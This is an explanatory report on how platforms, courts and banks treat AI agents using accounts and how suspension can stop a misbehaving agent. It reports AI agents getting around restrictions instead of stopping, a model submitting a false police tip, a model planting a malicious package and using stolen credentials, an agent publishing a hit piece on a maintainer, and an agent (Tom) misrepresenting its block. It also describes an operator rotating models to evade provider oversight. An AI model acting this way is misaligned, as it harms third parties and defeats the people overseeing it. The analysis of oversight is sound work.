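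Google doesn't have to give notice if doing so would harm a user or compromise an investigation or the security of its services. These exceptions could cover nearly any suspected spam bot or hijacked account, so an operator can't count on a warning in the cases most likely to involve an agent. If a product's own terms conflict with Google's general terms, the product's terms prevail for that product. December's promise to Antigravity users is therefore useful to them, but it doesn't help an agent that works only in Gmail.

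Microsoft has a specific clause for suspected hijacking. If it reasonably suspects that a third party may use an account fraudulently, it may suspend the account until the owner reclaims it, and it may have to disable access to some or all of the content. This can happen to an owner who has done nothing wrong. Google's three listed grounds concern breaches, legal demands or harmful conduct. None of them fits Noah, the developer whose dormant account Google mistook for a hijacked one in November, although Google states that the list doesn't limit its other rights.

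X could suspend an account even if it followed all of the automation rules. According to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, the October terms allow X to suspend an account for prolonged inactivity, for legal risk to the company, or if serving the user is "no longer commercially viable".

### An account that only an agent uses

Some platforms let a person hold an account that only software uses. GitHub allows this through machine accounts, and Discord through bot accounts. X allows fully automated accounts if they use only the API, are labeled as automated and are linked to a human-managed account.

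Suppose the shopkeeper opens a new Gmail account by hand, passes the sign-up checks herself, connects the agent through OAuth, and states in the signature that an AI assistant writes the messages. Neither Google's general terms nor Gmail's policy prohibits any of these steps. Google objects to using multiple accounts to get around its rules, but she isn't doing that. The arrangement seems to comply, although Google doesn't explicitly say so. A filter that looks for signs of a bot will still find many of them.

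She would have to be more careful with Outlook. Microsoft forbids false or misleading information at sign-up, so she should register in her own name and not the agent's. She must keep her password confidential and may not transfer her credentials "to another user or entity". A program on her own computer is probably not a user or an entity, but a company that runs an agent for her on its servers is an entity, so typing her password into the company's browser is harder to defend than granting a token.

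Microsoft also closes an Outlook inbox if the holder doesn't sign in for a year. An agent with a token can read mail without anyone using the normal sign-in page, and the agreement doesn't make clear whether that counts as signing in. An operator who never signs in could therefore lose the mailbox even if the agent answers messages every day. Signing in occasionally would prevent this and give the operator a chance to review what the agent has sent.

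An agent can't be the account holder under any of these contracts. GitHub requires a human to accept its terms. Proton limits its Lumo terms to persons and legal entities. X doesn't let anyone too young to make a binding contract accept its developer agreement, which implies that whoever accepts it must be a person. Providers therefore treat an "agent-held" account, meaning one under the agent's own name, as belonging to a person or organisation.

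That works when a person has signed up or at least asked the agent to sign up. But an agent with free use of a computer may open a webmail account without being asked, which is what worried Willison about AI Village. GitHub would treat an account opened that way as unauthorised, and Proton would terminate a Lumo account opened that way. Google and Microsoft don't specify who, if anyone, has agreed to the contract when an agent accepts it without its operator's knowledge.

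## Can a user authorise an agent that the platform forbids?

The pottery shopkeeper lets her agent post to the shop's social page through a browser. If the page is on X, the contract she accepted forbids this and her consent doesn't change that, so X can suspend the account. It is less clear whether the agent's posting is also illegal, and whether X could sue the company that made the agent. In the United States, both questions depend largely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking. The leading decision on AI agents, from August 2026, went against the platform, but the facts of that case don't apply to many agents.

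### Breaking a contract and breaking into a computer

X could suspend the shopkeeper and sue her for its losses from the breach, which would be very small. X generally can't enforce its terms against a developer who never accepted them. But the CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", whether or not they accepted any terms. Both companies and prosecutors can use it, and a court can order a violator to stop accessing the computer.

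*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists what a company must prove when it sues under the CFAA. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Nearly every computer on the internet counts as "protected". Congress never defined "without authorization", and the Act doesn't specify whose permission matters when one party holds the account and another owns the server.

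### How courts have read "without authorization"

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) comes closest to the shopkeeper's problem. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. In a 2008 promotion, it offered users $100 for recruiting friends and, with the users' permission, sent invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power in a letter to stop and blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

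The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power could at first reasonably have thought the users' permission was enough. Once Power received the letter, it knew that Facebook refused, so any further access was without authorisation. The court compared Power to someone who has the key to a friend's safe-deposit box but also needs the bank's permission to be in the building. The bank can throw him out if he turns up with a shotgun. The bank in this comparison has a good reason to refuse, but the court didn't require Facebook to have one. A platform could apparently send the same letter to keep out a competitor.

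The court limited its decision by holding that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Facebook won because it had refused Power directly and Power had ignored the refusal.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and worried that a broader reading would make criminals of people who broke trivial website rules. The Court left open whether only a technical barrier can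 put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to scraping. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their workers might leave. When LinkedIn told it to stop, hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order requiring LinkedIn to allow access while the case continued. The appeals court upheld the order, reasoning that the CFAA probably doesn't cover pages anyone can view without a password, because no gate restricts access to them.

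hiQ still lost in the end. Later in 2022 the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. So a company can stay on the right side of the hacking law, at least as far as public pages are concerned, and still owe money for breach of contract. The decision also gives little help to an agent in someone's mailbox or shopping account, because a password protects those.

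### What Perplexity's agent did on Amazon

Unlike these cases, *Amazon v. Perplexity* involves software that works inside a password-protected account from the account holder's own computer. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant shops. The user asks for an item, and the browser opens Amazon in the user's own account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's machine then carries out the instructions.

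Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. The judges relied on this point. Rijo traces it to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

The Assistant did not identify itself to Amazon as an AI agent. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the browser name in each page request) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) recounts that Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter in late 2025 and that Perplexity called it bullying. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar Californian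 law.

Amazon's case resembled Facebook's against Power in that Amazon had explicitly refused permission and Perplexity had continued. Amazon also complained that Perplexity hid when its agent was shopping and sent sensitive data to Perplexity's own servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Amazon's appeal brief, quoted in Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law.

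Perplexity replied that its agent did nothing a person with a browser couldn't do. It compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon answered that a browser displays pages passively, while Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Both comparisons are partly right. Unlike autofill, which enters what the user has already chosen, the Assistant may choose the product, but it does so at the customer's request.

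### The rulings so far

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from customers' accounts. An article in JOLT Digest explains that she treated the user's consent as separate from the platform's authorisation and found that Perplexity lost its right to access the accounts when Amazon revoked permission. This was a straightforward application of *Power Ventures*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before its start date of 17 March, so the ban never took effect.

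At the hearing on 11 June, one appeals judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban, according to *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026). On 4 August, the three judges threw out the injunction and returned the case to the district court.

The judges based their decision on the word "access", which they took, following *Van Buren*, to mean entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or company. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Power's own systems, by contrast, had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a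 user's machine. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

The judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't decide whose permission counts as authorisation. Under *Power Ventures*, which is still good law, a platform's refusal can override a user's consent when a company itself accesses the platform's computers.

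The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The judges were also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued, among other things, that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but that would mainly harm the customer. An injunction, they wrote, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

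FindLaw (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider, describing the tool as "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The usual 90-day limit for asking the Supreme Court to take the case runs out on 9 December. Comet can shop on Amazon in the meantime. The lawsuit remains undecided, since every ruling so far covers only what should happen while it continues.

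### Which agents and users the ruling protects

Rijo tells retailers that they face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". That overstates a decision in which the judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Courts outside the western states don't have to follow it, and even within those states, a small difference in how an agent works could change the result.

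Where the browser runs matters most. OpenClaw sends page requests from the shopkeeper's spare computer, and Comet also sends them from the user's own machine. Grok Bot sends them from its cloud computer. Cooley warns that makers face more legal risk when their agents don't use the customer's computer as a relay. This is an odd basis for a legal distinction, because the user may have given the same permission and the website may suffer the same harm in both cases.

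An agent's independence could matter too. The judges noted that the Assistant can't operate without the user's direction and the instructions from Perplexity's servers. But an OpenClaw agent running on its schedule may answer a comment without anyone asking for that particular reply, which makes it harder to argue that the shopkeeper was the one using X's computers at that moment.

If the user is the person who accesses the site, the platform might pursue the user instead, a possibility the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments published with McCarthy's article. The older cases give the shopkeeper some protection. X gave her a valid login, *Power Ventures* requires more than a breach of terms for liability, and *Van Buren* suggests that using a valid login in a forbidden way isn't hacking. Her position would be much weaker if X had suspended her and she then let the agent back in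 through another account.

The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its site through its terms of service. They also left open claims under tort law, which covers wrongs such as interfering with someone else's property. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for quickly buying scarce tickets. Perplexity might likewise lose to Amazon under another law. Perplexity has avoided a court order, but the ruling doesn't require Amazon to give the Assistant access, and Amazon can close a customer's account or try to detect and block the agent.

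### The banks' restrictions of October 2026

Large American banks took that practical route in October. Meta had launched its AI assistant, Muse, the month before, and customers were giving such agents their banking passwords. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) and *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) report the following positions.

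| Company | Restriction on outside agents | Related plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No access to client accounts until the bank's own protective tools are ready | Its own "Smart Cash" sweep |
| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits while it works out who is liable | Liability rules, written with agent developers |
| Citigroup | No logging in and no transactions | Read-only data through certain approved providers |
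| Charles Schwab | No moving of money; it blocks Muse dozens of times a week | Its own tool, Charley |

Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo followed, and are also blocking agents and rewriting their terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, which summarises an investigation by the news site Axios. By the end of the month, Bank of America was telling customers to stop sharing passwords with agents, according to Collins (2026), in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords with AI*. Meta is the agent maker in this dispute, not the platform, though its own filters locked out a Muse user in November.

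JPMorgan spoke of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America argued that a human should approve money leaving an account, and wanted customers to be able to trace funds that an agent has moved. The banks also find it hard to tell an agent from its owner, since many agents use the customer's real password. Tom's Hardware mentions some that telephoned the bank.

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank must usually refund most of a payment that a consumer didn't authorise. That protection generally doesn't cover payments made by someone the customer gave the login to, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Congress wrote this exception with relatives and employees in mind. If an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held for the purposes of hacking law, a bank could argue that any payment it makes is the customer's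 own, even one the customer never wanted. The argument that protects Perplexity could therefore leave a customer bearing the loss from an agent's mistake. Lawyers expect such disputes to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

The banks have another reason to keep agents out. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move idle cash to an account that pays between 3.3% and 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profits. That is close to a worst case, because many people keep cash in a checking account to pay bills, but the banks have told regulators that they worry about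 agents moving deposits.

### Reading an account and moving money from it

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, gives consumers a legal right to some information about their own accounts. The Act's definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for that person. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would require banks to share this information, free of charge, with outside companies the customer had authorised.

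The right covers information, not the power to make payments. The banks' new policy follows it fairly closely, since they block agents from moving money but let approved services read balances. A budgeting agent can still work if it gets its data from one of those services. But an agent someone sets up at home with OpenClaw may have no such connection, and giving it the account password breaks the bank's terms. The shopkeeper's business account would probably fall outside Section 1033, because the law covers products for personal and household use.

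Access for authorised companies may also become more expensive. In August 2026 the Bureau was moving to drop the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either the banks or the financial-technology companies to sue, depending on the details. High fees could undermine the banks' security aims, because more customers will be tempted to hand over their passwords if agent makers can't afford the official connection.

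### Security, competition and the customer's choice

Platforms argue that a customer can't consent on behalf of everyone else. An agent that reads a social-media page for its owner may send screenshots of other people's posts to the agent's maker. A bank may have to refund or investigate a payment that an agent was tricked into making. Automated visits can also cost a platform money, although this is a weak complaint against an agent like the Assistant, which loads roughly the same pages as a human shopper.

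Agent makers and their supporters argue that people have always used tools to deal with companies, and that a company shouldn't get to choose its customers' tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Perplexity also told the court that Amazon's ban aimed to stifle rivals. Amazon had its own shopping assistant, Rufus, when it sued. JPMorgan is likewise building a cash sweep while it keeps out agents that could do much the same job. ElizaOS's developers made a similar accusation against X, but they dropped their lawsuit before any court could rule on it.

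A company's commercial interest in blocking outside agents doesn't show that its security concerns are false. What it offers those agents is better evidence of its motives. Bank of America is negotiating liability rules with agent developers, which would be pointless if it only wanted to keep them out. JPMorgan has said only that outside agents must wait until its own tools are ready. If it then lets them in, its stated reason will look much more credible.

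Goldman doesn't think the law can settle this neatly. He writes that websites need the power to shut out hostile traffic but will also claim more of it than they need. Letting every site enforce its preferences through hacking law would expose ordinary people to serious legal risk for failing to read the terms, but if no site could do so, Amazon's clear refusal would have no force under that law.

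Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent is harder to defend than its claim that customers may use one, because a customer's right to use a tool doesn't require hiding it from the platform. But Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse, because Amazon had already said it would not authorise the Assistant, and an agent maker has little incentive to identify its agent to a platform that will only block it.

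American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes special accounts for agents at the brokerage Robinhood, which keep the agent's money separate, limit what the agent can do and include a kill switch. Robinhood leaves the risk of loss with the customer, while the big banks say nobody has yet agreed to bear such losses.

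## Can suspending an account stop a misbehaving agent?

An operator can stop an agent completely, but only after noticing a problem and deciding to act. An account provider can act even when the operator is asleep, unreachable or unknown.

Suppose the pottery shop's agent misreads a supplier's message and concludes that one of the glazes contains lead. At 2 a.m. it starts emailing past customers to warn them, one message a minute. Google's systems block the account at 2:40, after 40 people have received the false warning. The shopkeeper gets up at seven and discovers the problem because she can't sign in. Without the block, 300 people would have received the warning by then.

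Outside enforcement also helps when the operator knows what the agent is doing and doesn't mind. Most of the 42,000 reply bots that X removed in July were there to build an audience, so their owners had no reason to stop them. Even a well-meaning operator may be too forgiving of an agent they set up. The people affected then depend on the account provider to step in.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, view this power much less favourably. They write that platforms have almost unlimited discretion to block agents, often do so in secret, and rarely distinguish a malicious bot from an agent acting with a user's permission. They would allow restrictions only to address a concrete harm, using the least restrictive means available. Stopping the false lead warnings would easily pass that test, but suspending the shop's page because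 software announced a new glaze would not. Secret restrictions also lose one of the main benefits of enforcement, since an operator who doesn't know about a block won't look for its cause.

### What a suspension leaves running

At 3 a.m. the scheduler on the shop's spare computer starts the agent again. Gmail returns an error, but the agent still has its model, its instructions, its notes about the glaze and a customer list it downloaded from Drive last week. The browser is also still signed in to the shop's social page, so the agent might well post the warning there, where more people would see it.

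Suspending the whole Google Account would not change this. The mistake itself is stored on the computer, and Google can't correct it.

An agent's instructions can also change over time. OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's personality in a "soul" document, and the default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." Scott Shambaugh, a programmer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in February 2026, quotes the line in a follow-up to his original description of the attack. If an agent writes something harmful into that file, the text stays there until someone edits it, no matter how many times the agent's account is suspended.

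### Four places to stop an agent

| Stopping point | Who can use it | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Account provider | All use of that service or login, including the owner's | The program, its notes, its other accounts and its model |
| Token or session | Operator or account provider | The agent's access by that route | The owner's own use, and the agent's access by any other route |
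| Machine | Operator, or the company that rents out the machine | The whole program, in every account at once | Copies on other machines |
| Model access | Operator or model provider | New decisions | Scripts already scheduled; the agent itself, if it switches to another model |

Revoking the token does the least damage. If Google cancelled the agent's permission to use Gmail, the shopkeeper would keep her mail and could write to the 40 customers herself. But Google would have to be confident that the problem was the agent and not a thief with her password. A revoked token is also easier to overlook than a suspension. She might assume that the connection had expired and reconnect the agent in the morning, and the warnings would start again.

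Switching off the machine an agent runs on is the most complete way to stop it, but outsiders seldom know where that machine is. Google, for example, cannot access a computer in a pottery shop. SpaceXAI is better placed to stop Grok Bot because it supplies the cloud computer the agent runs on.

A model provider can sometimes see misuse that no single account provider would recognise, because the agent's instructions and reasoning pass through the model provider's systems. Anthropic (2026) describes cases of abuse of Claude that it observed from December 2025 to August 2026. But operators can switch to another company's model, and some use several from the start.

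AI developers have much more control over agents they run themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI can do this because it controls both the model and the job, so it doesn't have to find every account the agent is using. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem, which was the longest delay in the first incident below.

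### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

The police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody had forwarded it to them, and they found it in the website's records, labeled as spam.

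Account suspension played no part in this case, but the spam label had a similar effect. It kept an invented lead away from investigators without anyone having to know that an AI model had written it. The label didn't alert Anthropic, though, because a site that sets aside junk messages has little reason to write to their senders. After the tip was sent, 81 days passed before someone told the police about it by phone or message.

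Anthropic found most of its cases by reading its own records. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests in which the models were not supposed to have internet access. Anthropic looked for severe incidents first and then for lesser ones, which may account for some of the delay. Rijo also mentions that the operator of one affected web service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic, an outside warning of the kind that the spam label in Philadelphia did not produce.

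Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The police and da.gd could not have done that, because they could only protect their own sites.

Another Anthropic incident shows the limits of removing what an agent has published. During a cybersecurity exercise, the model Mythos 5 put a harmful package on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python code. A security company's malware scanner ran the package, which collected company credentials and sent them to the model. The model used the credentials to get further into the company's systems. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. The removal protected people who had not yet installed the package, but the model already had the credentials.

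### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun used a ten-day-old GitHub account to propose a small speed improvement to the library, according to a timeline by Longterm Wiki. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, and its maintainers had set this task aside to give beginners practice.

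Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh couldn't stop the agent from writing about him, even though he had kept its code out of matplotlib.

Shambaugh noticed the attack at once because the agent posted the link in the same discussion. Yet he reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was still active on GitHub days later and that nobody had come forward as its owner. An anti-abuse filter could easily miss a post like this because it was a single, fluently written article about one person, without the volume or repetition that helps identify spammers.

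While the operator was unknown, outsiders could turn only to GitHub. Under its registration rules, GitHub should at least have had an email address where it could send a warning. The agent's blog was also at a GitHub web address, so GitHub could have taken down both the account and the attack posted there. Speed would have mattered, because about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent.

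GitHub would have found it harder to stop the agent permanently. Shambaugh considers two explanations for the post. A person may have told the agent to write it or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it, or the attack may have developed from the agent's soul document, which the agent could edit. In the first case, the person could have opened another account. In the second, suspending the account would not have deleted the document.

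The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator also rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This made it harder for any provider to notice the attack, and a provider that did notice could have cut off only its own model.

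Longterm Wiki quotes Shambaugh's observation that the operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. This is good evidence for a check independent of the operator. The operator could have switched the machine off at any time and had presumably seen, or could have seen, the story about the attack, which was one of the most discussed in programming that week.

The operator eventually shut the agent down. The agent's GitHub profile announced that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Publicity probably led to the shutdown, which no company's enforcement had achieved. Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be shut down, but he wanted GitHub to keep the account as a record of what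 happened.

### Tom on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers acted sooner against an agent that had done less harm. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial AI company Covexent, had an agent named Tom edit the encyclopedia because he thought important subjects were missing. The agent began editing as TomWikiAssist in the first week of March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), and wrote articles on topics such as Constitutional AI, a method for training language models.

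Editors who read the articles grew suspicious and questioned the account, and Tom admitted that it was an AI. They didn't need mouse movements or browser fingerprints to identify it. An editor called Chaotic Enby then blocked the account because Wikipedia requires approval for bots and Tom had none, as Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* describes.

The block still let Tom write on its own talk page. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, Tom used the page to ask "any uninvolved editor" to consider filing a formal complaint on its behalf, and the volunteers then blocked it from that page too. "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," Tom wrote in a passage quoted by 404 Media.

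In a post called "The Interrogation" on its GitHub-hosted blog, Tom described the block as "fair" but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and left out the complaint it had tried to bring. Gizmodo reports that Tom also posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to warn other agents.

One editor had tried to stop Tom with text meant to make its model, Claude, refuse to continue, but it didn't work. Only Jacobs and the model provider could reliably have stopped Tom through the model, so the volunteers had to rely on blocking the account.

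The block still achieved the volunteers' main aim, which was to stop the account from making unapproved bot edits to Wikipedia. An agent that complains on its operator's blog is a nuisance to the people it names, but it isn't adding unchecked articles to an encyclopedia. If an agent were harassing someone, a block would help the victim little if the harassment moved to another website.

Tom's posts are also uncertain evidence of how agents behave when left alone. Jacobs said he might have suggested that Tom write about what had happened, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. He called the block an "overreaction", so an operator who learns of a problem from a platform may still disagree that there is one.

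### What agents do when something blocks them

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives more direct evidence of how its models respond to obstacles. It covers cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw, or got around limits on what it could reach. In most of them, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and that it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

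Suspending an account prevents an agent from completing its task. If agents try to get around suspensions as they do other restrictions, an agent that loses its mailbox may look for another way to send the message. Baby Mia, the agent that Meta locked out of a countertop company's pages, wrote to regulators, journalists and a senator. AI Village's agents turned to email when their Reddit campaign failed.

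Anthropic was searching for cases in which something had gone wrong, so its finding doesn't mean that Claude works around most restrictions. Suppose models meet 10,000 restrictions and stop properly at 9,900 of them. If 80 of the other 100 cases are workarounds, they make up most of the bad cases but happen at only 0.8% of restrictions. As Rijo points out, Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts reviewed, so the real rate is unknown.

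Models don't always persist, either. Anthropic concluded that, in the more serious cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier in the year, the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. One model repeatedly tried to abandon its task after finding that it couldn't reach its target, SecurityWeek reports. These models had been instructed to attack a system, not answer a shop's mail, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to what a suspended office assistant would do.

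Persistence is hard to train out of agents because people usually want some of it. If a supplier's order form is broken, the shopkeeper would be pleased if her agent emailed the order instead, but she would not want it to open a new mailbox after Google had closed hers. The agent may get a short error message in both cases, and it has to work out whether something is broken or it has been refused access. She can reduce the risk by telling the agent to stop and message her phone whenever an account rejects it, as long as the alert doesn't depend on the suspended account.

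Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a fuller response that Anthropic has built into its own tests. A classifier detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Google can block the shop agent's next email and notify the shopkeeper, but it can't end the task. The agent may keep trying to warn people about the glaze until she gets to the spare computer.

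## What does a suspension take away from the people supervising an agent?

After the shopkeeper switches off the spare computer, she still has to find out what the agent sent, warn the people who received it and repair whatever it changed. Most of the records she needs are in her Google Account, so if Google stopped the agent by suspending that account, she can't get to them.

### What an operator needs after an incident

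She needs the exact wording of the sent messages and the addresses they went to. She also needs customers' replies to find out who has already acted on a false message. The sign-in history would help her work out whether anyone besides her and the agent had used the account, and earlier versions of the stock list and invoices would let her undo the agent's edits. She also has to get into the newsletter tool and the other services that use her Google login, in case the agent acted there.

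| What she needs | During a temporary lock | During an account-wide suspension | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent messages and addresses | Available once she passes the check | Only in a data download, if Google offers one | Only in recipients' inboxes and her own copies |
| Customers' replies | Available once she passes the check | Out of reach, apart from any in a download | Gone, unless customers resend them |
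| Sign-in history | Available once she passes the check | Probably out of reach | Gone |
| Earlier file versions | Available once she passes the check | Doubtful, since a download may hold only the latest version | Gone, unless she kept copies |
| Services that use the Google login | Available once she passes the check | Only if the service offers another way in | Only if the service offers another way in |
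| The agent's log on the spare computer | Available | Available | Available |

Google tells people with disabled accounts that they may be able to sign in and download data from "some Google Services", but doesn't list the services. In August 2021, it added a warning that it may refuse a download after certain violations, including account hijacking. Hijacking here seems to mean breaking into someone else's account. But Google also has good reason to refuse a download whenever it suspects an intruder, since a thief who had taken over the shopkeeper's account would want her data. If her agent looks like a hijacker, she could therefore lose the download too.

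The time a supervisor has to save anything also varies. When Google disables an account over age requirements, it gives the user 14 days to sign in and download their data, according to its *Update your account to meet age requirements*. Google told Noah, the developer whose account it disabled by mistake in November, that it would not consider deletion for almost 11 months. Meta was much less generous to Camille Hanson, who had nearly a million followers and ran an English-teaching business from Portugal. Constantin reports that Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her it would permanently delete all her information.

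An operator may also learn of the suspension late. Google explains it when the account holder next signs in, but sends an email or text message only "in some cases". An operator who has handed the mailbox to an agent may not sign in for days, and the agent may record the suspension as an ordinary failed request.

### One incident in two orders

Suppose the shop's agent reads an email about a craft market closing down and concludes that the shop is closing. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, it starts writing to the 500 people on the customer list, one a minute, to tell them their gift vouchers expire on Friday.

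| Time | The shopkeeper acts first | Google acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The agent sends the first false notice | The agent sends the first false notice |
| 9:40 | The agent is still sending | Google suspends the whole account after 40 notices |
| 10:00 | A customer phones about a voucher | A customer phones, and the shopkeeper finds that she can't sign in |
| 10:10 | She revokes the agent's token after 70 notices and stops the program | She reads that a bot may have used the account, stops the program and appeals |
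| 10:30 | She saves the sent messages, the sign-in history and the agent's log | She finds 40 addresses in the agent's log but can't check them against the sent mail |
| 12:00 | She sends 70 corrections from the shop's usual address | She starts phoning the customers whose numbers she has |
| 17:00 | She has answered most of the replies | She has reached 20 of the 40 |
| Friday, 9:20 | She has nothing left to correct | Google restores the account, and she writes to the other 20 |

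Google's faster suspension spares 30 people a false notice and freezes the mailbox, so the agent can't delete anything. When the shopkeeper acts first, the agent keeps its access for 70 minutes and could in principle delete some of the messages it sent. If the sender had been a thief, Google's suspension would have locked him out too, but revoking the agent's token would not have.

If the shopkeeper acts before the suspension, she has a complete list of recipients and can write to them from an address they recognise. If the suspension comes first, she could open a new mailbox on Tuesday and write to the 20 people she can't phone. But they would get a message about vouchers from a strange address on the same day as an odd one from her real address, and a careful customer might well mistake the correction for the fraud. She also couldn't see replies to the false notice, so she wouldn't know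 who was already on the way to the shop with a voucher.

Google could suspend the account when she sends her corrections, because seventy similar messages sent at noon look much like the seventy the agent sent that morning. She would do better to send them in small batches.

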